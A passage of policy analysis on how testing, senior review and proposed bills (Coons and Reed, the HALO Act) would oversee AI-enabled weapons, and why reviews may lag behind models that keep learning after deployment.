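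Testing and senior review can find a weapon's recurring mistakes before they kill anyone. If a model confuses snow-covered buses with troop carriers, trials in snow should reveal it, and the army can then correct the model or avoid using the weapon in winter. No individual approver is well placed to discover such a pattern. However, reviewers don't know the circumstances of a particular attack, and their findings may not reach the people who use the weapon, as happened with the Patriot.

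Reviews also become outdated, especially for weapons that keep learning after deployment. Under the Coons and Reed bill, a verification would last three years, although an enemy can change its camouflage in a week. The HALO Act would require a new review if a variant's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differed materially from those already approved. That is workable for a model that engineers update twice a year, but a weapon that keeps learning might differ materially from the approved version by the end of its first day in use. Both bills would require the Pentagon to monitor weapons for changes that call for more testing, but the testing could take longer than a day, so it might never keep up with the changes.
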